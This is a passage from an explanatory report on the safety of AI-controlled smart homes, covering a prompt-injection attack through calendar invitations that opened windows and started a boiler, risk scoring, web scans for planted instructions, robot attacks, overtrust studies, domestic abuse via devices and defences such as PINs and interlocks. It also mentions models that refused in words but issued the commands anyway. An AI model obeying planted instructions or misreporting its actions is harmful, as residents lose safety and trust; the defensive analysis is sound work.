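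"Likelihood" is also a misleading name for the mean of these factors, which measure how easy an attack is. They don't account for how many people want to open a particular stranger's window, or how many homes have motorized windows. A rating of "very likely" means that a competent person could carry out the attack today with a laptop, but it is not a forecast that anyone will.

With the proposed defences, the mean falls to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6, or about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely". The impact stays the same because the window, once open, is as dangerous as before. The risk falls from critical to medium for the window and from high to low for the boiler.

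These later scores are the researchers' estimates of what an attacker would need. They did not attack an assistant that had all the defences in place. The estimates are also very close to 1.2, the upper limit for "unlikely". If any one factor were a point higher, the mean would be 8/6, or 1.33, and the attack would count as "moderately likely". The window would then be a high risk and the boiler a medium one. This would happen if an attacker needed three weeks of preparation instead of several months.

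The estimate applies best to the first person who gets past the defences. If that person published a working method, others could copy it with a laptop in an afternoon, and the mean would return to about 2.5 until the company fixed the fault. SafeBreach's route through notifications also suggests that getting past the defences may be easier than assumed in the table, though this evidence is limited because Google's defences were not exactly the set scored in the paper.

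The full list of ratings puts the home attacks next to the others.

| Outcome | Risk as found | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Windows open | Critical | Medium |
| Video of the user streams to the attacker | Critical | Medium |
| Attacker obtains emails | Critical | Medium |
| Worm spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Attacker obtains meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| Phishing | Very high | Medium |
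| Boiler starts | High | Low |
| Lights turn on | High | Low |
| Assistant reads out abuse | High | Low |
| Attacker learns the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Calendar events disappear | Medium | Very low |
| Phone downloads a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 outcomes (71%) were originally rated high risk or worse, but the paper gives 73%. The researchers may have counted 11 of 15 rows, because the results table lists video streaming twice, once for an invitation and once for an email. The discrepancy doesn't change any of the individual ratings.

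### Attacks outside the laboratory

The researchers did all of this on their own accounts. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, said at the time that real cases of prompt injection were "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Wen has an obvious interest in saying so, but Google handles an enormous amount of email and is better placed than most to notice such cases.

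Brodt, Nassi, Schneier and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Only the Gemini study ended with an effect on physical devices. Most of the other attacks stole data or ran an attacker's code. The first real financial loss on the list came in November 2024, when someone posed as an administrator and got an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The attacker wrote to the agent directly, so no other user's assistant was involved.

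The attacks on the list became more elaborate over time. The researchers divide an attack into seven possible stages, from getting text into the context to the final harm. None of the three cases from 2023 had more than three stages, but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 had at least four. One of the added stages is persistence, in which the malicious text survives to be read again. A poisoned invitation persists just by staying in the calendar, where the assistant can read it again whenever the user asks about that week. Because the list mixes demonstrations with real incidents, the trend may reflect what security researchers were working on more than what criminals were doing.

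In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for real attacks on the public web. It scanned web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive, for known patterns of injected instructions, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. According to SecurityWeek, the scan found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance for AI systems, as well as some malicious instructions.

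Some web pages tried to make a visitor's assistant delete all the files on the computer, but Google thought this was unlikely to work. Google mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be running "experiments or pranks" and did not use the advanced methods in recent research (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*).

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that a separate investigation by the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests organised tools, but that neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports real cases of web-based prompt injection.

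So people outside research do plant instructions for AI systems, usually crude ones. How far this applies to homes is less clear. Google left social media out of the scan and had to discard a very large number of false positives, many of them articles that quoted injected instructions to explain them. A bigger limitation is that the scan covered an archive of public web pages, while the attacks on Gemini came through private invitations and emails. The scan is better evidence about assistants that browse the web, which would expose a home only if they could also control its devices.

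No public report up to late 2026 seems to describe a criminal using a hidden instruction to open someone's window or start a boiler. This is only limited reassurance, because victims might never find out. A resident who came home to an overheated flat would probably blame the thermostat or a forgotten routine, and the log would show an ordinary command from the resident's own assistant.

There are also good reasons to think such attacks really are rare. A burglar who used this method would have to wait for the resident to ask about the calendar, then be near the right building while the window was open. A thief can steal email from another country and make money from it more easily. Someone with a grudge against a particular person has more reason to try this method, and may also be among the known senders whose invitations the calendar accepts.

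The attack seems to have been practical in early 2025 and to be harder now against Google's assistants, and it has probably harmed few homes, if any. That could change as assistants gain more permissions. Forcepoint's researchers consider an AI system that can only summarise pages a low risk, but one that can send emails or make payments a valuable target, and the same reasoning applies to an assistant that can open windows.

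### When the output moves motors

Robotics researchers have also studied this problem. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on robots that take their plans from language models, and ask what changes when a model's output is motion instead of text.

Robots are harder to attack than chatbots in one way, because the attacker needs a plan the robot can carry out rather than just forbidden text. Methods that fool chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. An attack called ROBOPAIR therefore adds a second language model to check that the robot would accept the commands.

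An attacker does not have this difficulty with a home system, because opening the window takes a single command that the assistant already issues correctly many times a year.

Whether a command is harmful also depends on the surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Similarly, opening the bedroom window is helpful on a warm afternoon but could let burglars in when the resident is away for the weekend. A filter that examines only the words of a command can't distinguish the safe case from the harmful one. It would need information about who is at home and, ideally, where the request came from.

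The survey also describes models that refused a request in words but issued the commands anyway. In a home, this would be worse than an open failure, because a resident who heard the assistant say it couldn't open the window would have no reason to check. Anyone testing a home system for this kind of attack therefore has to check what the devices did as well as what the assistant said.

Robots take in more than text, and attackers could exploit each kind of input. Researchers have misled robots with altered images, false readings from laser distance sensors and fake spoken orders. One team intercepted the traffic between a robot and its model in the cloud. An attacker who did this could replace the model's command to stop cleaning with a command to continue, even if the model itself worked perfectly. The attacker would need access to the network connection, which is much harder to get than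 an email address.

The comparison has limits, because a robot can injure someone directly, while most of the damage from an open window depends on rain or a burglar getting in. But Brodt and colleagues list humanoids alongside windows, lights and heating as things that injected instructions could control, and note that what the assistant can do sets the limit on the harm. If the resident later connects a humanoid to the same assistant, instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, which could previously control only the window and the boiler, may also be able to control the robot's arms.

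## People in the home: trust in a talking machine and control over others

An attacker who can't get an assistant to open a door may still get a person to do it. In experiments in the United States and Belgium, robots that couldn't unlock a secured door got through by asking passers-by for help. People in a connected home also have to trust each other. Whoever holds the account can control the locks, heating and lights, and may use them against others in the household.

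### Warranted trust and overtrust

Trust in a machine is warranted when it matches what the machine can do. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, call this calibrated trust. Distrust means trusting a machine less than its abilities justify, and overtrust means trusting it more. A resident who gets out of bed every night to check a reliable lock distrusts it. If the lock senses only its bolt, the speaker can announce "locked" while the door is ajar, and a resident who goes to sleep because of that announcement overtrusts the lock.

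People can also be wrong about intentions. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) defines overtrust as the belief that a machine will not deceive people or put them at risk. This belief can be false even if the machine has no intentions of its own, because the person operating it may have bad ones.

People judge machines mostly by their own experience, which is a poor guide to rare failures. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari holiday while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they chose between a safari trip, with no way to phone home, and a dull drive to another village to check that the cat had eaten. As the robot kept working, trust rose quickly and participants checked less often. In the fourth week the robot failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant had gone on safari on those days. Demonstrations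 of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect on trust.

A few weeks without a failure are limited evidence that a device is reliable. Suppose a device has a 13% chance of failing on any day, independently of the other days. It has about a 5% chance (0.87²¹) of working for 21 days in a row. Three good weeks are therefore strong evidence that a device doesn't fail every other day, but only moderate evidence that it doesn't fail about one day in eight.

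A home's record can be even weaker evidence of safety, because some of its routines may never have run. The summer routine that opens the window at 26 degrees does nothing all winter, so a trouble-free winter is no evidence that it is safe.

### Voice, name and persona

A speaker with a name and a pleasant voice gives people some of the cues they use to judge each other. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a language model's follow-up questions and expressions of empathy affect how competent and trustworthy people think it is. A confident tone makes statements sound more authoritative, and models often use the same tone for statements they have made up.

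Friendliness alone seems to increase people's trust in a machine only a little. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 115 people chat by text with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and rate them on seven-point scales. About half the participants chatted with versions that varied in warmth and competence. They rated the most competent versions 2.3 points higher on trust than the least competent, but the warmest only 0.6 points higher than the coldest. Warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points, while competence did not significantly affect those ratings.

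The other participants met chatbots that varied in empathy. Showing an understanding of the user's feelings raised trust by about half a point, but appearing to share them did not.

These results are only mildly reassuring for a home, because participants judged competence in conversation. A home assistant can speak just as fluently when it has chosen the wrong heater, so people may trust it to control the heating because it talks well.

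In at least one study, a persona had a much larger effect. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a test with ASHAs, community health workers in India. In clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. When the chatbot had a friend persona, they followed 90% of its incorrect advice, significantly more than with a neutral version.

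How a company describes its product may matter less. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people trusted AI agents less when they didn't think of them as human-like. But *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, 2024) surveyed 954 people about two fictitious AI systems and found that those who read human-like descriptions were no more likely overall to trust the systems than those who read plain ones. Reading about a product is a much weaker experience than talking to it every day, so a speaker's voice could still affect trust.

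### Robots at locked doors

Booth and colleagues tested whether people would let a robot into a building it had no right to enter. In March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories, where residents need a card to open the door. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its phrases. As people approached, it asked, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors told residents not to let others follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

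The 72 trials involved 108 people. In some, the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others, it carried a box of cookies and had the branding of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers invented.

| Robot and request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

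With the disguise, people on their own let the robot in 76% of the time, up from 19% without it. Many who met the plain robot said they didn't know what it was for, whereas almost everyone who met the disguised one thought it was delivering cookies. Groups usually let the robot in with or without the disguise.

People on their own helped the plain robot leave about twice as often as they helped it enter. The difference was not statistically significant, but a comparison of 10 people with 16 could easily miss a real one. The results therefore don't establish Booth and colleagues' conclusion that people on their own were as likely to help the robot enter as leave.

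It is also unclear how well holding a door open measures trust. One participant admitted letting the robot in only to share a video of it. In 15 trials people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Some may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about their concerns. The researchers suggest that others may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. Trust probably played some part, since people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38).

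The experiment had no human intruder for comparison, so it doesn't show that people trust a robot more than a human stranger carrying cookies. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. A robot may be no better than a person at getting in, but its operator doesn't have to be at the door and risk being caught.

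Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tried something similar in Ghent with Pepper, a humanoid social robot. They placed it near a badge-controlled door to the secured part of a building whose lower floors house a public library. Staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. Of 20 people, eight let Pepper in, eight ignored it, and four staff members challenged it and refused. The researchers then gave Pepper a pizza to deliver and returned around lunchtime. Staff let it in every time, on about a dozen occasions. The pizza gave Pepper a reason to be there and explained why it couldn't open the door itself.

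Wolfert and colleagues also ran two very small tests of what people would tell Pepper or do for it. In the first, an operator speaking through the robot obtained about one piece of personal information a minute from five people, including details useful for resetting passwords. In the second, Pepper gave four people a list of cleaning chores. All four plugged an unknown USB stick into a computer when told to, and three opened a sealed envelope. The researchers caution that these people may have been obeying the experimenter rather than the robot.

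If a delivery robot asked the same question on the landing of the example flat, the resident could let it in with one spoken command. The assistant would be working correctly, since the resident would have the right to open the door.

### Following a robot through smoke

People have also followed a robot in an apparent emergency after watching it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues with 42 volunteers, mostly students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first entered the wrong room and drove in circles, while for others it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

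The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through. All 26 participants in the main test followed it, according to Booth and colleagues. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

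Robinette's team had expected the robot's earlier mistakes to make people less willing to follow it, as they had in the team's computer simulations. The researchers suspect that volunteers under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. The volunteers may also have assumed that following it was safe because they were in a university experiment and the organisers had given them the robot as a guide.

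Wagner (2021), who worked on the 2016 experiment, warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that laboratory results may not show how people react in a real emergency. He also cites another group's simulated evacuation, in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The 26 out of 26 result therefore shows that people can trust a faulty robot far too much, but gives little idea of how often they would.

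### How much carries over to a speaker

People don't seem to trust a smart speaker much less than a robot, even though the speaker has no body. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots, cites one study that found no significant difference in trust between the two. After failures, however, people were more willing to keep using the robot.

*Botson* (2026) compared a voice-only assistant with a robot that used the same language model, GPT-4o. When asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, participants averaged 3.00, the neutral midpoint of a five-point scale. They found the voice-only assistant more helpful, partly because its voice sounded more natural.

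Ratings like these don't show that a speaker could repeat the robots' success at the doors. People hold doors partly out of courtesy to whoever is waiting, and a speaker doesn't wait at doors. But a speaker can announce that a delivery has arrived and ask whether to unlock the door. If the resident says yes without checking, the risk is much the same as with the cookies or the pizza.

The newest evidence on how readily people believe an assistant comes from text chat. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They each then discussed five of these questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some language models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

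When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which models to trust, and followed the helpful ones 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful models persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust in the models tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

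The questions were hard, so it was reasonable for participants to seek help. An earlier group, choosing between two answers to each question, got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. A resident knows much more about their own flat than about those questions, and can walk to the door to check it.

Still, the result matters for a home because residents get quick feedback about lamps but very little about locks. They could learn quite accurately how far to trust the assistant with lamps, then wrongly extend that trust to the front door. Ullrich and colleagues list such inappropriate generalisation among the causes of overtrust.

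### The account holder and everyone else

Suppose a couple live in the example flat, and one of them installed the speaker, the lock and the thermostat. Both can speak to the assistant and turn the lock by hand, but the partner who installed the devices may be the only one who can add users, change the lock's codes or read its history. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, cite earlier research in which whoever set up the devices had the most power over them and could deliberately limit other residents' access.

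Most disputes over how to run a home are ordinary, such as when one partner wants 19 degrees and the other 22, or when one switches the household to an assistant the other dislikes. Couples argued about heating before thermostats were connected, but both could usually reach the dial. The account holder of a connected thermostat can change the temperature from work, and the person at home may not know whether a partner, an automated routine or a fault is responsible.

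According to Rogerson (2024), in *Etsi report protects consumers from IoT misuse*, the same controls can be used for coercive control, a pattern of abuse that may include invasions of privacy, harassment and physical assault. A single change of temperature looks the same in ordinary use and in abuse, which differ in the pattern of behaviour and in whether the other person can object without fear.

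### Watching, confusing and confining a partner

By 2018, people were calling helplines and shelters about connected homes. *Thermostats, locks and lights* quotes a newspaper report about callers who felt they were going crazy. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. Another caller said the code for her front door changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there.

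Stephenson and colleagues collected more detailed accounts between June 2022 and April 2023. They interviewed three survivors of abuse and 17 advocates from eight US organisations. Advocates support survivors or represent them legally. The interviews covered 39 cases involving connected devices.

Some abusers used devices to watch their partners. A garage door or alarm system that records each use can show when someone leaves and comes home, as can a motion-activated light. One survivor compared living with such devices to "feeling like you're in jail". In another case, an abuser learned from a smart speaker when the survivor would be at the grocery store and confronted them there. The lock and presence sensor in the example flat could also reveal someone's daily comings and goings without a camera.

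Others used the devices to harass or confuse people by flickering lights, changing the temperature or talking through a speaker. In one case the flickering lights kept a survivor awake and the temperature changes raised the energy bill. When nobody admits to the changes, the person at home may start to doubt their own memory, which is the aim of gaslighting. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) points out that an abuser could also use a speaker to delete alarms or alter calendar events, so that a partner misses appointments and seems disorganised.

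Abusers can also restrict where a partner goes and whom they can contact. One changed the code on a shared smart lock and shut the survivor out of their home. Another disconnected devices to stop the survivor from seeking help, and a third changed the Wi-Fi password. Someone who expects to be questioned about every entry in the lock's history may stop going out, even though a lock with an inside knob can't trap an adult in the flat.

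Participants mentioned these uses less often than hidden surveillance. Fourteen of the 20 mentioned hidden trackers and 13 mentioned hidden cameras. By the paper's count, seven mentioned harassment through heating, lights and similar devices, but its list repeats one advocate, so the number may be six. Five mentioned activity records from home devices, and two mentioned blocked access.

The figures don't measure how common the abuse is, because the researchers looked for people who had encountered it, mainly in the Midwest. Stephenson and colleagues consider it less common than other abuse through technology, which typically involves phones and online accounts. Some cases may also go uncounted because survivors can't prove what happened.

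An abuser may still have access to devices in the home after moving out. According to ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*, some abusers leave devices on the home network specifically to use them later, and those devices can reveal whether anyone is home. An abuser can use that information to find someone there.

### Why ordinary security checks don't stop it

Security checks usually establish who someone is and whether they have permission, and an abusive account holder passes both. Virus Bulletin's *We cannot ignore the increased use of IoT in domestic abuse cases* (2018) points out that abusers often use the official apps and in many cases installed the devices themselves. Recognising the account holder's voice would only confirm that the command is authorised, and a request for approval might go to the abuser's phone.

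*Abuse Vectors* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern "intended use" because the device works as designed. Fixing software faults doesn't help, since the abuser isn't exploiting any. Slupska and Tanczer's *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* analyses a smart lock to show how seemingly neutral design decisions can make controlling behaviour easier.

Turk and colleagues trace the problem to threat modelling, in which designers list what could go wrong. Microsoft's widely used STRIDE method covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privilege. It covers only two of the five threats from abusive partners that Slupska and Tanczer identified. Turk and colleagues therefore propose another list, HARMS, and apply both methods to a smart speaker.

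| HARMS category | Example with a smart speaker | Closest STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Loud music at night, or an uncomfortable temperature | None |
| Access and infiltration | Giving commands through the owner's account | Spoofing, escalation of privilege |
| Restrictions | Giving another adult a child's account | Denial of service |
| Manipulation and tampering | Secretly changing calendar events and routines | Tampering |
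| Surveillance | Listening through the speaker, or reading its history | Information disclosure |

Even where the categories overlap, designers who use only STRIDE may guard against the wrong person. They might protect the speaker's history from a stranger who steals a password but let the account holder read everyone's requests. Turk and colleagues found that each method identified some threats, such as hardware tampering, that the other covered poorly, so they recommend using both.

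HARMS is better for finding these threats than for suggesting remedies, as its designers acknowledge. "Restrictions", for example, could cover both a parent limiting a child's purchases and someone treating an adult partner as a child. The software would need information about the relationship to distinguish the two.

Evidence is also hard to gather because many devices don't record who changed a setting. One advocate told Stephenson and colleagues that a message such as "This username is changing the temperature" would help. Even when a device keeps a record, a partner who shares the device may be able to delete entries. For this reason, one survivor couldn't confirm that a partner was watching through a video doorbell.

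Assistants that make mistakes also give abusers an excuse. If the heating goes off on a freezing night, an abuser can plausibly blame a misunderstood request or an old routine. The same uncertainty can lead someone to suspect a partner when the cause was a fault. Stephenson and colleagues found that ruling out abuse was difficult, and that some survivors still felt watched after a search found nothing.

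Switching off all the devices isn't always safe. An abuser who still lives in the home would notice, and attempts to stop the abuse can provoke more of it. Survivors may also be looking for somewhere to live, fighting over custody or seeking a restraining order, which leaves little time to learn how to reset a router.

### Tenants, children and carers

A landlord who installs a smart lock and keeps the main account has much the same power over a tenant. The landlord may need access in an emergency, such as a burst pipe, but the account may also show when the tenant comes and goes, and let the landlord change the code during an argument about rent. A new tenant would have to ask who still has access, because they can't tell by looking at the lock.

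Parents have good reasons to limit what a child can do with a speaker, but children may not understand who else can hear what they tell it. Wolfert and colleagues cite a study in which children aged four to six were asked to keep secrets but readily told them to a robot. They also cite evidence that robots can put social pressure on eight-year-olds. These findings are about robots, so a speaker may have a weaker effect. But if parents can read the speaker's history, they may see what a child has confided to it.

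A paid carer's workplace is someone else's home. A family that checks the lock's history to confirm that the carer came may also learn how long each visit lasted and when the carer stepped outside. Carers can also have power over clients, because a carer who manages a client's account can control the client's door and heating.

### Independence for disabled and older people

Voice control lets some people do things alone that would otherwise require help. Someone who can't get out of bed can unlock the front door for a carer, close a window when it rains or turn up the heating at night. A person with weak hands may find a spoken command easier than a key, and a blind person can ask for the temperature when the thermostat shows it only on a screen. This gives them privacy as well as convenience, since they would otherwise often have to wait for someone to come into the room.

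Newer assistants accept less exact commands, which could also help. Someone with a poor memory no longer has to recall that a lamp is called "bedroom two", though people whose speech the software recognises badly may benefit much less.

Such benefits change what counts as a safe system. If an assistant refuses a valid request to unlock the door, a resident who can walk to it is inconvenienced, but one who can't may go without care. An outage has the same unequal effect. Distrust can also do harm if it leads someone to give up a reliable system that would have let them live alone for longer.

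People who depend on an assistant are less able to check it. A resident who can't reach the front door has to rely on the speaker's report that it is locked, and may need the relative who set up the account to fix any problems. A presence sensor that alerts a daughter when her mother hasn't moved by ten in the morning could bring help after a fall, but it could also show the daughter how often her mother gets up at night. Her mother may be glad of this, but she has a real choice only if she knows what the sensor reports and can turn it off without losing control of her heating and front door.

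## Limits on what the assistant may do

A resident who can't reach her front door needs limits on the assistant that prevent wrong actions but still let her open the door by voice. Makers and households can choose from several kinds of limit, but none prevents every wrong action. Most also make the assistant less convenient, which matters most to people who have no other way to work the lock.

### Choosing the devices

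The simplest limit is to leave a device unconnected. If the bedroom window's motor works only from a wall switch, the assistant can't open the window, whatever it mishears or reads.

Home Assistant limits voice control device by device. According to its guide *Exposing entities to Assist*, an owner must "expose" a device before anyone can control it by voice, so that nobody operates a lock or garage door by accident. The owner decides separately for Google Assistant, Alexa and Assist, Home Assistant's own voice assistant. For example, an owner can expose a lamp to all three without exposing the lock to any of them.

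According to Google, connecting the Gemini phone app to Google Home gives the app access to the same homes and devices as the user's account, including any devices the household adds later. A resident who connects the app when the home has only three smart lamps, then adds a window motor a year later, may give Gemini access to the motor without deciding to.

Lists of permitted devices can also be wrong. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, a Home Assistant forum post, Linwood reports that the default settings had exposed one of two door locks to the assistant, although Linwood expected neither to be exposed. An owner with hundreds of devices could easily overlook such an error.

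Even a correct list misses indirect effects. In the window example, the assistant only changed the heating, and an old routine opened the window at 26 degrees. Blocking the assistant's access to the window motor would not have prevented this.

### PINs and phone locks for doors

Most makers let people connect a lock but add a second check before it opens. *Secondary User Verification*, Google's guidance for device makers, has the most detailed rules. It requires a PIN before the assistant unlocks a lock, opens a door, garage, gate or window, or disarms an alarm. Google won't certify a product without this check. The guidance advises against accepting a simple yes or no as confirmation for security devices, although that is enough for locking a door.

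When someone asks the assistant to unlock the door, the lock company's service requests a PIN. The assistant asks the person for the PIN and sends the command again with it, and the service decides whether it is correct. Because the assistant doesn't check the PIN itself, a language model that has misunderstood a request can't approve its own command. The lock company can also vary the check, for example by skipping the PIN when a resident's key fob is near the door. The company is also responsible for blocking further attempts after too many wrong PINs.

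Google wrote these rules for Google Assistant, and its newer software doesn't yet support all of them. In mid-2026 the lock maker Nuki told customers that Google Home didn't support locking or unlocking by voice, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation on actions that need a PIN. The Gemini phone app can't carry out such actions either. Google describes the app's home controls as "for convenience only" and warns people not to rely on them where a failure could cause injury.

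Google's PIN requirement also leaves a gap, because it covers windows but not blinds or shutters. A motor that its maker registers as a shutter therefore doesn't need a PIN. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, noted that when Google first let Gemini control homes, it excluded gates, cameras, locks and doors but included window coverings. He took the exclusions as a sign that Google had thought about prompt injection "at least a bit". The calendar invitation attack a year later used this kind of window device.

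Amazon leaves unlocking by voice switched off until the owner enables it. When the feature was new, Consumer Reports found that owners had to re-enter their account password and set a PIN, which people then had to speak every time. Three wrong attempts disabled the feature. *Why can't I use the Alexa app to unlock the garage door*, a help page from the garage door opener maker Meross, describes the same arrangement with a four-digit code.

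Limiting attempts to three gives someone guessing at random a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding a four-digit code. Without the limit, a program that spoke one code every ten seconds would find it after about 5,000 tries on average, or 14 hours.

In Apple homes, the phone usually takes the place of the PIN. According to the *Apple Home Feature Guide* from eufy, another lock maker, the user must unlock the iPhone before Siri will open the door, and unlocking from a HomePod speaker doesn't work. Apple's HomePod guide includes "Is the front door locked?" as an example request, but no example of unlocking. Other locks may behave differently, since Apple's page on voice recognition mentions controlling secure accessories from the speaker.

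Home Assistant leaves more to the owner. *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, an older thread on its forum, quotes documentation under which Google Assistant can't open locks, doors or garages until the owner sets a PIN, though it can close and lock them without one. The quoted documentation doesn't list windows. The person who quoted it hesitated to connect locks and alarms to Alexa without similar protection.

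A PIN works well against commands that come from a television or a calendar invitation, because neither contains the code. But it doesn't identify the speaker. Wyze, which makes locks, tells its customers that anyone speaking to a Google Home device can unlock the door with the PIN. A guest who overhears the code can use it the next day, and a controlling partner who installed the lock probably chose the code. The protection also disappears if the resident keeps the code in a note that the assistant can read.

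Requiring users to unlock a phone avoids eavesdropping, but it doesn't work for someone in bed whose phone is in the kitchen. It also irritates people who can reach theirs. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), an Apple customer complains that having to unlock the phone defeats the purpose of a hands-free speaker, and asks how to avoid the check. If enough people bypass it, the check will protect fewer homes than its designers expected.

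### Asking first

Confirmation requires the assistant to get a person's approval before it acts. It is suited to catching mistakes that a person would recognise immediately, such as choosing the wrong heater. If the assistant had asked before opening the window during the phone call, the resident would have said no.

The wording of a confirmation question affects whether the person can catch a mistake. In one of Google's examples, the assistant says it is dimming the light and adds "Are you sure?" In another, it asks whether the person really wants the air conditioner to heat to 28 degrees. Only the second question would reveal a wrong temperature. The device maker's service supplies that number, so the question doesn't depend on a language model's description of what it is about to do. For temperature settings, Google requires this kind of confirmation only on air conditioners in Japan.

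If the assistant asked for confirmation of every action, its questions would soon become useless. Suppose it carries out 40 actions a day and each confirmation takes ten seconds. The household would spend nearly seven minutes a day answering, and would hear 14,600 questions a year. If one action in 1,000 were wrong, the right answer would be yes for the other 999. People in that position tend to say yes before they have taken in the question, which is known as confirmation fatigue.

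Suppose the assistant asks only about locks, windows and unusual heating, which come up three times a day. Its questions take 30 seconds a day and total 1,095 a year. Most of the other 37 daily actions involve lamps and music, where people notice mistakes at once.

Even so, at the same error rate, only about one of those 1,095 questions a year would concern a mistake. Asking less often gives people less practice at saying yes, but yes is still almost always the right answer. For "no" to be the right answer more often, the assistant has to ask when something looks odd. It might ask when nobody is home, when someone wants 27 degrees in a flat that normally stays at 20, or when the request came just after the assistant read an email.

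A spoken yes can also come from the wrong person, or from a television. Sending the question to a phone avoids this, but if it always goes to the account holder's phone, that person can veto requests from everyone else in the home. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at SafeBreach got around a voice assistant's confirmation step, a flaw that Google fixed in November 2025 and SafeBreach made public in June 2026. Someone who has fallen may also be unable to answer.

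### Keeping outside text away from the motors

PINs and confirmation apply only after the model has issued a command. Two other controls can stop a stranger's message from triggering the command.

One limit is to separate the services, so that software that reads email can't operate the boiler. A household can do this crudely by disconnecting Google Home from the Gemini phone app. For Google's speakers, a settings page shows which calendar, communication and home control services are linked. If the household disconnects them, the assistant can no longer carry out requests that combine them, such as warming the flat in time for a visitor whose arrival is in the calendar.

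Designers can instead keep both services and separate their contexts. Google's partial separation didn't stop the 2025 attack, because the stranger's words still reached the main model. In a stricter design, the model that reads the calendar would have no access to devices. It would give the planning model only fixed fields, such as a date and a time, and send the event's title straight to the loudspeaker. The hidden instruction would then never enter the context of a model that can control devices.

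This works for dates, but not for tasks that depend on the message itself. If a plumber emails to explain which radiator to turn off and why, fixed fields can't hold the explanation, so the resident would have to read the email and give the command personally.

The other control is to block device actions after the model has read outside text. A small program between the model and the hub records when an email, invitation or web page enters the context. It then rejects commands to open the window or door until the assistant restarts with an empty context. The resident's "thank you" wouldn't lift the block, because the invitation would still be in the context. The program also doesn't need to recognise malicious text, which is the hard part for classifiers.

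The ban on actions when outside text is present only works if the program recognizes that the text came from outside. It might miss a sign in front of a camera, or a false memory that an earlier message planted. The ban also has to cover creating routines. Otherwise the model could read a malicious email and create a routine to open the window the next day, which the hub would run when no outside text is present.

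The main drawback for residents is that some refusals would seem arbitrary. Someone who had just asked about the day's appointments would have to start a new conversation before asking the assistant to open the window. Such mixed conversations are common now that assistants accept follow-up requests without a wake word. A milder version of the rule would leave lamps unrestricted and require a PIN for the window.

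### Why an interlock is different

An interlock is a fixed limit built into a device or controller that no command from the assistant can override. Boilers have long had one that shuts off the burner when the water gets too hot, whatever the thermostat setting.

Telling the model about the limit is not enough to enforce it. The assistant's maker could add "never set the heating above 24 degrees" to the model's standing instructions, but other text in the context can lead the model to ignore that sentence. Even if the model followed it 999 times out of 1,000, an attacker could keep rewording a message until one version worked.

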